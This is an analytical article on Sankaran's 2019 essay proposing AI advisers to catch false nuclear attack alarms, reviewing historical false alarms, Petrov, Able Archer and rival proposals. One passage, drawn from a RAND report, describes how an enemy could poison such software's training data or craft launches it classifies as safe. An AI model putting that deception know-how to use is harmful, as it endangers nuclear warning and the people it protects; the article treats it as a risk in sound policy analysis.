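# Jaganath Sankaran's 2019 essay on artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control

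## Nuclear attack warning and its automation before 2019

Jaganath Sankaran argued in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* that artificial intelligence should help leaders recognise a false alarm of nuclear attack and hold back. Sankaran, a missile and nuclear policy scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, published the essay on 25 April 2019 in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security. A president who receives a warning of nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

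### From launch to the president

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, communication links, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass orders to its forces. The early warning system acts first, using satellites, radars and command centres to detect missile launches and assess whether they are an attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater described the American system in detail in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), after the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked them to look into that summer's false alarms. The equipment has changed since, but the warning sequence Sankaran described in 2019 is much the same.

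Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat from a Soviet intercontinental missile's engine within seconds of launch. Computers compare the heat signature with those of earlier Soviet launches, because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. The satellites can follow the missile only while its engine burns. Some minutes later, it comes over the horizon of a radar in the far north, which tracks the missile itself. This double check is called dual phenomenology. Two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles should both detect the attack before anyone believes it, because something that causes a false alarm in a heat detector will probably not cause one in a radar at the same moment.

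The data go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command in Colorado, whose officers weigh them against the available intelligence and pass an assessment up the chain of command. In 1980 three other command posts received the assessment: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and a reserve centre in Maryland. For submarine-launched missiles, these posts also received data directly from the satellites and coastal radars, so their officers could compare the sensor data with the output of NORAD's computers.

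If the data looked threatening or merely odd, duty officers at the four posts first held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference in the eighteen months to June 1980, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place. Most of the warning system's work was therefore dismissing detections. The senators explained that the detectors had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, so they also picked up many other things.

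### How many minutes remain

Sankaran gives missile flight times of eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory. The shortest times are for missiles launched from submarines close to the coast. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary, puts the possible warning time at 25 to 30 minutes from infrared satellites, about 15 from the northern radars, and three to seven from the coastal radars that watched for submarine launches in the 1960s. These figures come from different decades, so they allow only a rough estimate of the time left for a decision. An intercontinental missile flies for 30 minutes, and waiting for a northern radar to confirm the satellite report would leave about 15. In a false alarm of November 1979, the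 command posts took just under six minutes to judge whether the attack was real. If they started only at radar contact, about nine minutes would remain for the president to decide, the order to reach the launch crews and the missiles to leave their silos. This is roughly consistent with the three to seven minutes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed the president would have.

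For a submarine-launched missile with an eight-minute flight, the same six-minute assessment leaves only two minutes, even if a satellite detects the launch at once and nobody waits for a radar. Waiting for the radar may leave no time. Hart and Goldwater added that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the system might work at full strength only until the first missile landed.

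The shortage of time matters most under launch on warning, which means launching a retaliatory strike after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. The argument for it is that silos, bombers and command posts may not survive to retaliate later. But the leader can't wait to see whether anything explodes, which is the one conclusive test of a warning. A false alarm can therefore start a war that a country planning to ride out the first strike would avoid. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command whose work the National Security Archive cites, thought American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when planners added a "launch under attack" option to the war plans and so loosened the older insistence on confirming an attack first. Fred Iklé, whom Sankaran quotes, objected more bluntly that anyone who promised a totally reliable and safe launch-on-warning posture was a fool.

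### Computers for bombers, then for missiles

The automation of air defence began before intercontinental missiles existed. In 1953 the US Air Force contracted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory to build an experimental control system on Cape Cod, in which several radars fed their sightings to a Whirlwind I computer. This system grew into SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of computer centres that combined radar reports of approaching bombers and directed fighters and missiles against them. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) trace its troubles in detail in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history written for the Pentagon. The first plan called for 46 centres. The New York sector, the first to open, began work in June 1958, less than nine months after the Soviet launch of Sputnik made it clear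 that missiles would soon replace bombers as the main threat. SAGE could do nothing against ballistic missiles, and a handful of them could knock out its conspicuous blockhouses. The Air Force approved a plan for hardened centres in 1959 and cancelled it in 1960 because of the cost.

Sankaran goes straight from a 1966 remark by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to the closing of the SAGE centres, which leaves the impression that the system ended in the 1960s. It lasted much longer. McNamara decided in 1961 to keep SAGE as a peacetime system and to stop expanding its role in battle. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it became fully operational in 1963, with 24 direction centres, and ran until 1983. (Wainstein and colleagues date the completion of the basic system to December 1961.)

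Early warning radars detected objects more reliably than they identified threats. In the summer of 1958, the Air Force tested the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across the Arctic, by flying 73 sorties through it. The search radars detected every sortie, but their automatic alarms went off about 9,750 times, mostly because of clouds, ice and electronic interference. A second type of radar gave as many as four false alarms a minute, until its operators stopped trusting it. The first big missile-warning radar, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the moon, which the system classed as a possible missile attack. NORAD and SAC both treated the alarm as false because the system had predicted no points of impact, and engineers later added a filter.

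By then, nuclear weapons had developed faster than the means of controlling them. In 1961 McNamara appointed a National Command and Control Task Force under Earle Partridge, a retired Air Force general. Sankaran credits this group with advocating the formation of NORAD, but NORAD already existed. NORAD (2013) dates its creation to an agreement of September 1957 and its formal establishment to 12 May 1958, and Partridge had commanded it before he led the task force. The task force proposed a single supreme military commander and an emergency representative who could take over the president's war powers if the president and every successor could not be reached. Wainstein and colleagues report that both ideas met opposition in the Pentagon and the White House and were not adopted. In 1962 McNamara approved a less dramatic recommendation, a national system of linked command centres, two fixed,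 one on a ship and one in an aircraft.

According to the same history, the Pentagon's research and engineering office objected in April 1961 to building command around speed. It reviewed SAC's planned automated control system and found that the system would probably be worthless once nuclear weapons began to land. The system would therefore have to "race enemy missiles", and national leaders would have to choose immediately between an all-out response and none. The office judged this unacceptable, and McNamara cut the programme back.

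Warning kept getting faster. Infrared satellites, which the Air Force had first tested in 1960, were ready for regular service by the end of the decade and roughly doubled the notice that the northern radars could give. In 1972 NORAD began to link its sensors into one computer network. The GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the network had grown to 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. It also found that the network was years late and ran on standard military computers that NORAD had not wanted and that were too weak for the job.

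### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's warning display showed a mass attack, with more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to Carter in a memorandum, which William Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A simulated attack had entered the live system, which automatically sent it to other command centres. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that version. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion. Engineers were running the simulation to test NORAD's computers, and nobody could explain why it crossed into the warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

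Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed something wrong within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Brown told Carter that a threat assessment conference ruled the warning false in under six minutes; the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts to NORAD's formal assessment. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Daryl Kimball (2019) writes that US bombers and missiles went on full alert, whereas Brown reported that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but his account deserves more weight than one written forty years later, because he gave it in a top-secret memorandum to the president within two weeks of the event.

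A fault in communications equipment caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD checked its lines to the other posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent circuit in the device that assembled these messages failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:26 in the morning of 3 June, Washington time, SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, reports that six minutes in, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles and, shortly afterwards, 220 intercontinental missiles that had all apparently landed already. NORAD's own display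 received its data by a different route and never showed anything, so its officers did not know what their equipment was sending out.

SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines within two minutes, a precaution it took even when the data were doubtful. But Hart and Goldwater found that every command post decided within minutes that the warning was false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different data. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because procedure required it to do so during a threat assessment conference. On 6 June, when NORAD ran the same configuration to find the fault, the fault recurred and the bomber crews started their engines again.

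The best-known story about American nuclear warning comes from one of these alarms. Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The date is disputed. The National Security Archive places the story in November 1979, and Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, as does the figure 2,200, which is made up of twos and zeros, but the Archive relies on an account by former CIA director Robert Gates that blames an exercise tape.

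Hart and Goldwater wrote that the warning system as a whole had worked, since people had caught the machines' errors, and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argued that if the same faults had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, more nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. These views are compatible, because the officers judged well but had an easy comparison to make between a computer display full of missiles and working sensors that showed none.

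To fix the particular faults, NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million, changed the line-check message and installed a display of what it was sending to others. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Brown also worried that after enough false alarms someone would ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of bad data.

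Better message checks also could not help when the sensors had picked up something real. In October 1979 a falling rocket body registered on a coastal radar as a missile launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed for a while to be heading towards the United States. The GAO auditors thought NORAD could prevent a repeat of the computer failures, but they expected real objects to keep causing false indications, since nobody could design a system for every exception. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov would face a harder case in 1983, when the warning of an attack came from the satellites themselves.

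## What Sankaran argued in April 2019

Sankaran was a scientist at India's Defence Research and Development Organisation from 2003 to 2006, then earned a doctorate in policy studies at the University of Maryland. According to the LBJ School of Public Affairs' *Jaganath "Jay" Sankaran*, his early work on weapons design led to his interest in missile defence, nuclear weapons and arms control.

Sankaran's essay starts from a RAND report that raised the possibility of AI becoming a "trusted advisor" in nuclear command. He argues that in a crisis, such an advisor should look for evidence that an attack warning is false.

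### Overload and the fear of a mistake

Sankaran thinks people in the nuclear chain of command suffer from two kinds of stress. One is overload from too much information, too little time and the chaos of a crisis. The other is moral stress from the fear of causing death on an immense scale, perhaps by mistake.

Sankaran believes computers have already dealt with much of the overload. NORAD assesses the sensor data first, so the president considers one assessment instead of a mass of radar tracks. Since this system is already advanced, Sankaran expects future AI to add only "incremental improvements" to its speed and quality.

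He gives no figures for this claim, and it is more convincing for detection than for assessment. Software can't make a missile rise over a radar's horizon sooner. But if software had cut the six-minute assessment of November 1979 to two minutes, it would have freed another four, which is more than an incremental gain when a president may have only three to seven minutes to decide. Sankaran doesn't consider this possibility, and he never claims that AI would lengthen decision time.

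He also says dual phenomenology ensures speed, although it is mainly meant to catch errors. The warning system therefore already includes one way to question an alarm, and Sankaran is proposing another. His chronology of NORAD and SAGE is imprecise, but this does not affect his argument.

Sankaran mainly objects that faster processing does nothing to relieve the moral stress. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". A leader in this position bears responsibility for a nuclear war but has no independent grounds for believing or doubting the warning.

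The National Security Archive (2019) reports that Garwin saw launching under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé condemned it in the *Washington Post*. Sankaran closes with Iklé's remark about fools and asks how close AI could bring us to reliable and safe command and control. He does not discuss another possible response to Iklé, which is to give up launch on warning and so remove much of the time pressure.

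### An advocate or a classifier

Sankaran proposes an algorithm that could "argue in the face of overwhelming fear" that no nuclear launch is happening. It would check an alert from "other diverse perspectives" as well as the technical one. He doesn't say which perspectives he means, and political context alone would not be new, because NORAD already considers it. The algorithm would train on past false alerts and warning failures to develop benchmarks for quickly testing a new alert. Sankaran objects to making speed and accuracy the only goals, and wants AI to help people exercise judgment and prudence as well.

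He leaves open whether the adviser would report to NORAD's duty officers, their commander or the president, and whether it would do so before or after NORAD's own assessment. He also does not explain how much weight a president should give its advice if it conflicted with the judgment of NORAD's commander. In a submarine attack, if the adviser reported after NORAD's assessment, it might have only two minutes to do so.

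A more basic ambiguity is what the algorithm would do. Sankaran writes that it would "argue" against the prevailing fear and counsel restraint, which most naturally suggests an advocate that would always make the best available case for a false alarm, as a defence lawyer does for any client. Elsewhere he describes it verifying an alert's authenticity and testing its accuracy, which are jobs for a classifier that might conclude the alert was real.

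An advocate's conclusion should not change anyone's estimate of the danger, because it would be the same during a real attack. The advocate could still be useful if it pointed out facts the officers had missed, such as a test running on the same computers. A weak case would also be informative if the listeners could recognise it as weak in the time they had. The risk is that leaders would learn to ignore an adviser that always recommended the same thing, or would follow it during a real attack.

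Sankaran hopes that the algorithm would relieve moral stress by "reassuring decision-makers that they are sanctioning a valid and justified course of action". The classifier's conclusion would provide information, but when the classifier identified an attack as real, the reassurance would make it easier to launch. If the classification was wrong, the reassurance would have removed a doubt that might have prevented a catastrophe. The classifier could also make the opposite error and classify a real attack as a false alarm.

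Sankaran may have had a combination in mind, since in his introduction he imagines an algorithm offering "compelling evidence" of a false alarm. Such an algorithm might report only when it had found that evidence. But a president who knew this would take the absence of a report as a sign that the attack was probably real.

### Petrov's reasons

To support the proposal, Sankaran argues that individuals have prevented accidental nuclear confrontations by suggesting another explanation for an alert, acting on a "gut feeling" and disregarding protocol. He gives two examples, both from 1983.

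Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet early warning satellites on the night of 26 September. Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs what happened. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months before. Its computers reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which triggered a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the images they could see from the satellites' sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. A commission later reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting conditions.

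In the passage Sankaran quotes, Petrov mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, but he also gave a reason, which was that people don't start a war with only five missiles. Podvig finds two more reasons in Petrov's account: an attack out of the blue seemed unlikely, even at such a tense time, and the system was new and already known for false alarms.

Petrov was unusually well placed to judge the warning system. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning the system's software, which had gone into service before it was fully ready. Chatham House, the London policy institute, attributes his intuition to his experience of patchy warning systems.

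All this looks more like inference than instinct. Probability theory gives a simple way to set it out:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (chance of this alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of this alarm if there is none)

Petrov's belief that a surprise attack was unlikely lowers the odds of an attack before the alarm. The small number of missiles lowers the chance of seeing this alarm in a real attack. The system's poor reliability raises the chance of seeing it when there is no attack. Each reason affects a different term and makes a false alarm more likely, though Petrov presumably did not calculate this.

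This makes the case more useful to Sankaran than one decided purely on gut feeling, because programmers can write at least some of these reasons into software. A rule that treats five missiles as an implausible first strike is easy to write (though it would fail if an enemy did fire five). Reproducing Petrov's knowledge that his program was unreliable would be harder. An officer working with an AI adviser would need to know how reliable the adviser is.

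Petrov also said that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. Sankaran treats this fear as a stress that AI should relieve, but in his own example it seems to have helped by giving Petrov a reason to demand better evidence before he confirmed an attack. A machine that calmed him might have weakened that reason.

The claim that Petrov defied protocol also looks doubtful. In Podvig's account, the initial alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it up the chain of command. Evaluating alarms was part of the command centres' work.

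Podvig thinks people have somewhat exaggerated the danger. The Soviet Union had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack, partly because geography kept its radars from detecting missiles early enough. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it and the political leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which would have enabled the system to transmit a launch order but was not itself one. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

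The National Security Archive (2025) disagrees with Podvig about the doctrine. It published a CIA assessment based on secret Warsaw Pact writings, and reads it as evidence that the Soviet Union did plan to launch on warning. Podvig is more persuasive about the procedure because he can trace the successive commands through interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories. But he acknowledges that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are available, and that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone. Petrov made the right decision, but other people would probably have caught the error if he hadn't.

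Podvig describes two less famous incidents that support Sankaran's general point better. In both, people caught the error in the ordinary course of their work. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake and did not follow the order. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The simulated Chinese attack set off alarms as far up as the General Staff, and the early warning army's command centre cancelled them about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to hit.

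### Perroots and Able Archer

Sankaran's other example is Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general who, he writes, decided "not to respond to incoming nuclear alerts" in November 1983. There was no missile warning, though Sankaran's wording suggests one. NATO was holding Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces went on alert in response, and Perroots advised against raising American readiness.

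(The dates vary between accounts. Gordon Barrass, in an exchange of letters reproduced by Unredacted (2017), prefers 2 to 11 November for the exercise, with its nuclear part starting on the 7th. Perroots remembered a start on the 3rd.)

Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, recalled in *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989) that on the morning of 5 November he read a report about Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany. The divisions had been on heightened alert since the evening of the 2nd. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at thirty minutes' readiness, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied throughout the force. His analysts thought that one squadron was loading a combination of weapons it had never loaded before. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to increase the readiness of the real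 American forces. Perroots replied that they would watch carefully but the evidence did not justify an increase.

The Soviet alert was real, and Perroots had to judge what it meant. A classifier that checked only whether the alert was genuine would have correctly classified it as genuine, which would not have helped him. An advocate arguing that there was no alert would have been wrong. Sankaran writes that Petrov and Perroots both distrusted the data, challenged protocol and feared the moral consequences of nuclear war. Perroots's own account supports none of this. He accepted the report, answered his commander's question and remembered no more tension in Europe than usual.

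Sankaran takes the case from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study that the US government declassified in 2015. The board called Perroots's recommendation "made in ignorance" and fortunate. Sankaran quotes these words and the board's judgment that the officers running the exercise acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". But he leaves out the rest of that sentence, which explained that nobody had given the officers any guidance on what apparent changes in Soviet thinking might mean. He also inserts "[nuclear]" before the board's word "alert", which makes the episode easier to mistake for a missile warning.

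More information might not have produced more restraint. In December Perroots learned that a second Soviet air force, the 4th Air Army, had gone on alert and made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was "uncertain" what he would have advised if he had known in November what he found out later. In its reply to his memorandum, the CIA noted his concern that even with better intelligence another officer might recommend a precautionary alert, with serious consequences.

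News of armed bombers is a reason to raise readiness, but news that the Soviet side feared an attack is a reason not to, because raising readiness might confirm the fear. Perroots received much of his evidence of Soviet fear only in 1985, from the debriefings of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain. An AI adviser with the military reports but not the political ones could have made a dangerous response more likely.

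Historians also dispute how close the episode came to war. The board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article based on archives across the former Warsaw Pact, rejects the idea of a near miss. He traces most of the evidence for it to Gordievsky's recollections, and points out that the memoirs of Soviet policymakers don't mention Able Archer. Miles (2021) continued the dispute in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, which appeared in the magazine that had published Sankaran's essay.

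Miles's evidence also has gaps, because the KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars. The alert among Soviet air units is well documented, but much less evidence suggests that Soviet leaders were about to strike first. Perroots himself was unsure whether war had been "a possibility at all". The case therefore can't show that his restraint prevented a war. Miles cites sceptical studies from 2009, 2013 and 2016, which were already available when Sankaran wrote.

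The same episode involved an early attempt at computerised warning, which Sankaran does not mention. The KGB was developing a computer model, called VRYAN or RYaN, to compare the strength of the two sides and warn when Soviet weakness might invite an attack. Its analysts assumed that a clearly superior United States might strike, so any estimate of Soviet weakness also counted as evidence of danger. Through assumptions like this, the designers of warning software can partly determine its results in advance. The board quotes a 1988 American intelligence estimate that the model's results may have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. Miles thinks this is unlikely for 1983 because the project was still in early development.

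The board's recommendation bears on the choice between an advocate and a classifier. It criticised the 1984 American intelligence estimates for insisting that Soviet leaders did not fear an imminent conflict and explaining away the facts that didn't fit. On questions of national survival, it wanted analysts to set out every major interpretation and weigh each by how likely it was to be correct and how much risk the country would run by wrongly rejecting it. The board did not want a debate in which rivals displayed their "advocacy skills".

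Its method would suit a missile warning, which could mean a real attack or a false alarm. Suppose p is the probability of a real attack, M is the harm from failing to launch during one, and F is the harm from launching on a false alarm. Launching would do less expected harm than waiting only if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so p must exceed F ÷ (F + M). If F is nine times M, the president should be more than 90 per cent sure before launching. A country whose submarines can retaliate later has a smaller M, so it should demand even more certainty. With this method, an AI adviser would estimate p and show its evidence, while the president would still have to judge F and M.

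## Other proposals of 2018 to 2020 and how the essay was received

Between 2018 and 2020, American analysts proposed uses of AI in nuclear command that ranged from sorting intelligence reports to ordering a nuclear strike. Several of them, like Sankaran, started from the problem that a president would have only a few minutes to judge a warning.

### The RAND report behind the essay

Sankaran starts from a RAND report whose title he doesn't give, Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). He quotes its section on "AI as a Trusted Adviser" about "aids to decisionmaking". The report was about a year old when he wrote, since the World Economic Forum (2018) described it as new in April 2018.

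Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. AI researchers, nuclear specialists and officials discussed how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. They disagreed about decision support, software that advises a human decision-maker but doesn't make the decision. Some wanted only humans to give such advice, while others thought this was unrealistic, and the split seemed to follow age.

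Sankaran considers a trusted AI adviser worth having, whereas Geist and Lohn mostly consider it a danger. They thought that by 2040 an AI system might play parts of a military wargame better than any human. Commanders would then rate its advice at least as highly as a human adviser's, although success in a game would not show that it could handle a real crisis. They also thought that an adviser that had proved itself could reduce human error, and that AI could make early warning more reliable. They gave the Soviet false alarm of 1983 as an example, so the idea of using AI against false alarms was in print before Sankaran's essay. Sankaran added the proposal that an adviser should actively look for evidence that an alarm is false.

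Geist and Lohn also raise the problem of deliberate deception, which Sankaran never mentions. An enemy might tamper with the software's training data, or find a pattern of launches and trajectories that the software would classify as safe while the missiles were on their way. The second method would not require access to the software. Advisory software that checks for reasons to doubt an alarm would be an especially attractive target, because an attacker would want the president to be told that the alarm was false. The attacker might even strike in the mistaken belief that the trick would work. Submarines that could retaliate later would limit the damage from a successful deception, but only if the attacker took them into account.

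The most optimistic idea in Geist and Lohn's report is to give the adversary a copy of the algorithm, so that both sides would know what it treated as grounds for escalation. Geist and Lohn concede that the adversary might then provoke the other side as far as it could without triggering escalation. Sharing a copy of Sankaran's adviser would be riskier still, because an attacker could use it to learn which features make a real launch look false.

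### The dead-hand dispute

On 16 August 2019, almost four months after Sankaran's essay, the same magazine published a far more radical proposal. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide and respond. They allowed about 15 minutes for a submarine-launched missile, but quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick a fitting response and give the order.

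A dead hand is a system that would launch a retaliatory strike, or release the authority to launch one, if the national leadership were cut off or killed. The Soviet Union reportedly built one called Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it was supposed to work. According to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green's *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and could not reach the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker, who would decide whether to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's system would go further, because it could act on a warning alone, even with the president alive and reachable.

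Sankaran expected AI to add only incremental improvements to the speed of warning. Lowther and McGiffin similarly thought that AI assisting human decision-makers would ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". But while Sankaran concluded that AI should do something other than save time, they concluded that a human might have to leave the final minutes to a machine.

But under Lowther and McGiffin's scheme, software would still have to determine whether an attack was real, and the president would have to decide in advance what level of confidence would trigger a launch. Nobody could then step in, as officers did in 1979, to point out that the satellites and radars showed no attack. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that AI has failed in many ways, but they say almost nothing about false alarms.

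They consider an option that Sankaran leaves out. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways, and decide on its response afterwards. They object that this would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. They also consider striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent, or stationing missiles close to adversaries to frighten them into arms control. Missiles that close would also leave adversaries less time to recognise their own false alarms.

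In *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst and historian Luke O'Brien (2019) replied in September that the threat had hardly changed. He pointed out that Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives more warning. He added that Russia's nuclear torpedo could not reach a command post in Nebraska, and that cruise missiles had threatened Washington for decades. His point about the glider is only partly reassuring, because Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that existing ground radars would detect hypersonic weapons later in their flight, so the second sensor's confirmation would come late even if the weapon also arrived later.

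O'Brien wanted AI to be "a decision-aid, not the decision-maker", which is also Sankaran's position. He expected it to be used mainly before any alarm. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a nuclear storage site in the Arctic and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that connected such intelligence quickly could warn leaders of a danger or, just as usefully, reassure them that nobody was about to attack.

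O'Brien suggested gaining time through cheaper and more familiar measures, such as mobile command posts, a president's aircraft that could refuel in the air, and sealed instructions aboard submarines. These seem a better answer to a short decision time than anything Sankaran or Lowther and McGiffin suggest, because they make waiting less dangerous. O'Brien also doubted that software could cope in a war, when enemies would feed it false data and destroy the sensors and networks it relied on. He was criticizing the automated launch system, but the same objection would apply to an adviser that checked alarms against many sources.

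Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Pentagon's most prominent advocate of AI, also rejected the dead hand. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, quotes him on whether the country needed one: "my immediate answer is, 'No. We do not.'"

### Limited uses and their risks

In November 2019 Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener of Technology for Global Security, a Californian think tank, complained in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* that the argument had been too crude (Reiner and Wehsener 2019). They wanted to know which parts of the system could use deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. They identified 99 NC3 systems from public sources and, after interviewing specialists, judged about 39 per cent of them to be plausible candidates, mostly for routine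 work such as processing signals and carrying voice and data, and none for launch decisions.

They then suggested that more than 93 systems might be suitable. This matches 39 per cent of 240, their highest estimate of the total; the same share of their lowest estimate, 107, is about 42. The figure also depends on the systems missing from public sources being similar to the ones they found. None of the designers they spoke to had said they intended to use deep learning in these systems.

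Reiner and Wehsener list identifying false alarms and missed attacks among the possible benefits, but do not explain how this would work. They are more specific about the danger that errors could accumulate as one system passes information to the next. As a hypothetical example, if 39 systems each had an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting a report, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 32 per cent. They also ask how deep learning would affect dual phenomenology. This worry is reasonable, because similar software behind the satellites and the radars might make both fail in the same way. An AI adviser that relied on the same software would not be an independent check either.

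Horowitz and colleagues discuss most fully how automation affects the time leaders have to decide. They write that it can reduce that time by speeding up a conventional war until leaders fear losing before they understand what is happening. It can also give leaders more time by analysing data faster. And if the forces need less time to carry out a launch order, the president can wait longer before giving one, a possibility Sankaran overlooks. But a faster procedure has fewer steps at which someone might catch a mistake, and if both sides speed up, the result could be more dangerous for both.

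Horowitz and colleagues share Sankaran's hope that people and machines together could reduce false alarms, but they worry more about how people would treat the machine's advice. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when there is reason to doubt it. In the Iraq War in 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles had the final say on whether to fire, but still shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted the system's mistaken signals. People can also trust a machine too little. In experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing each make a mistake.

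One of their suggestions is much simpler than Sankaran's. The warning system would report only what its sensors detected, whereas Sankaran would add a second machine to check the first. The Soviet system showed Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike", although its satellites had detected only a flash. A screen that reported a flash would have left the interpretation to him, though this would have taken some time. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. Those odds were already a good reason to wait if a mistaken launch would do far more harm than failing to answer a real attack. An accurate display of uncertainty may therefore be enough for a leader to hold back, without the "compelling evidence" of a false alarm that Sankaran wanted an algorithm to supply.

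Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. They are discussing software that predicts an attack before it starts. Sankaran's adviser would examine an alarm after it sounded and could learn from a record of earlier false alarms, so the objection is weaker against his proposal. It still applies in part, because that record contains no real nuclear attack for comparison.

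They also explain why some governments might not want such an adviser. They report that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, because the officials fear that a surprise strike could destroy China's nuclear forces. A government with that fear would be reluctant to install software that recommended restraint. Restraint is less risky for the United States, which is more confident in its ability to retaliate.

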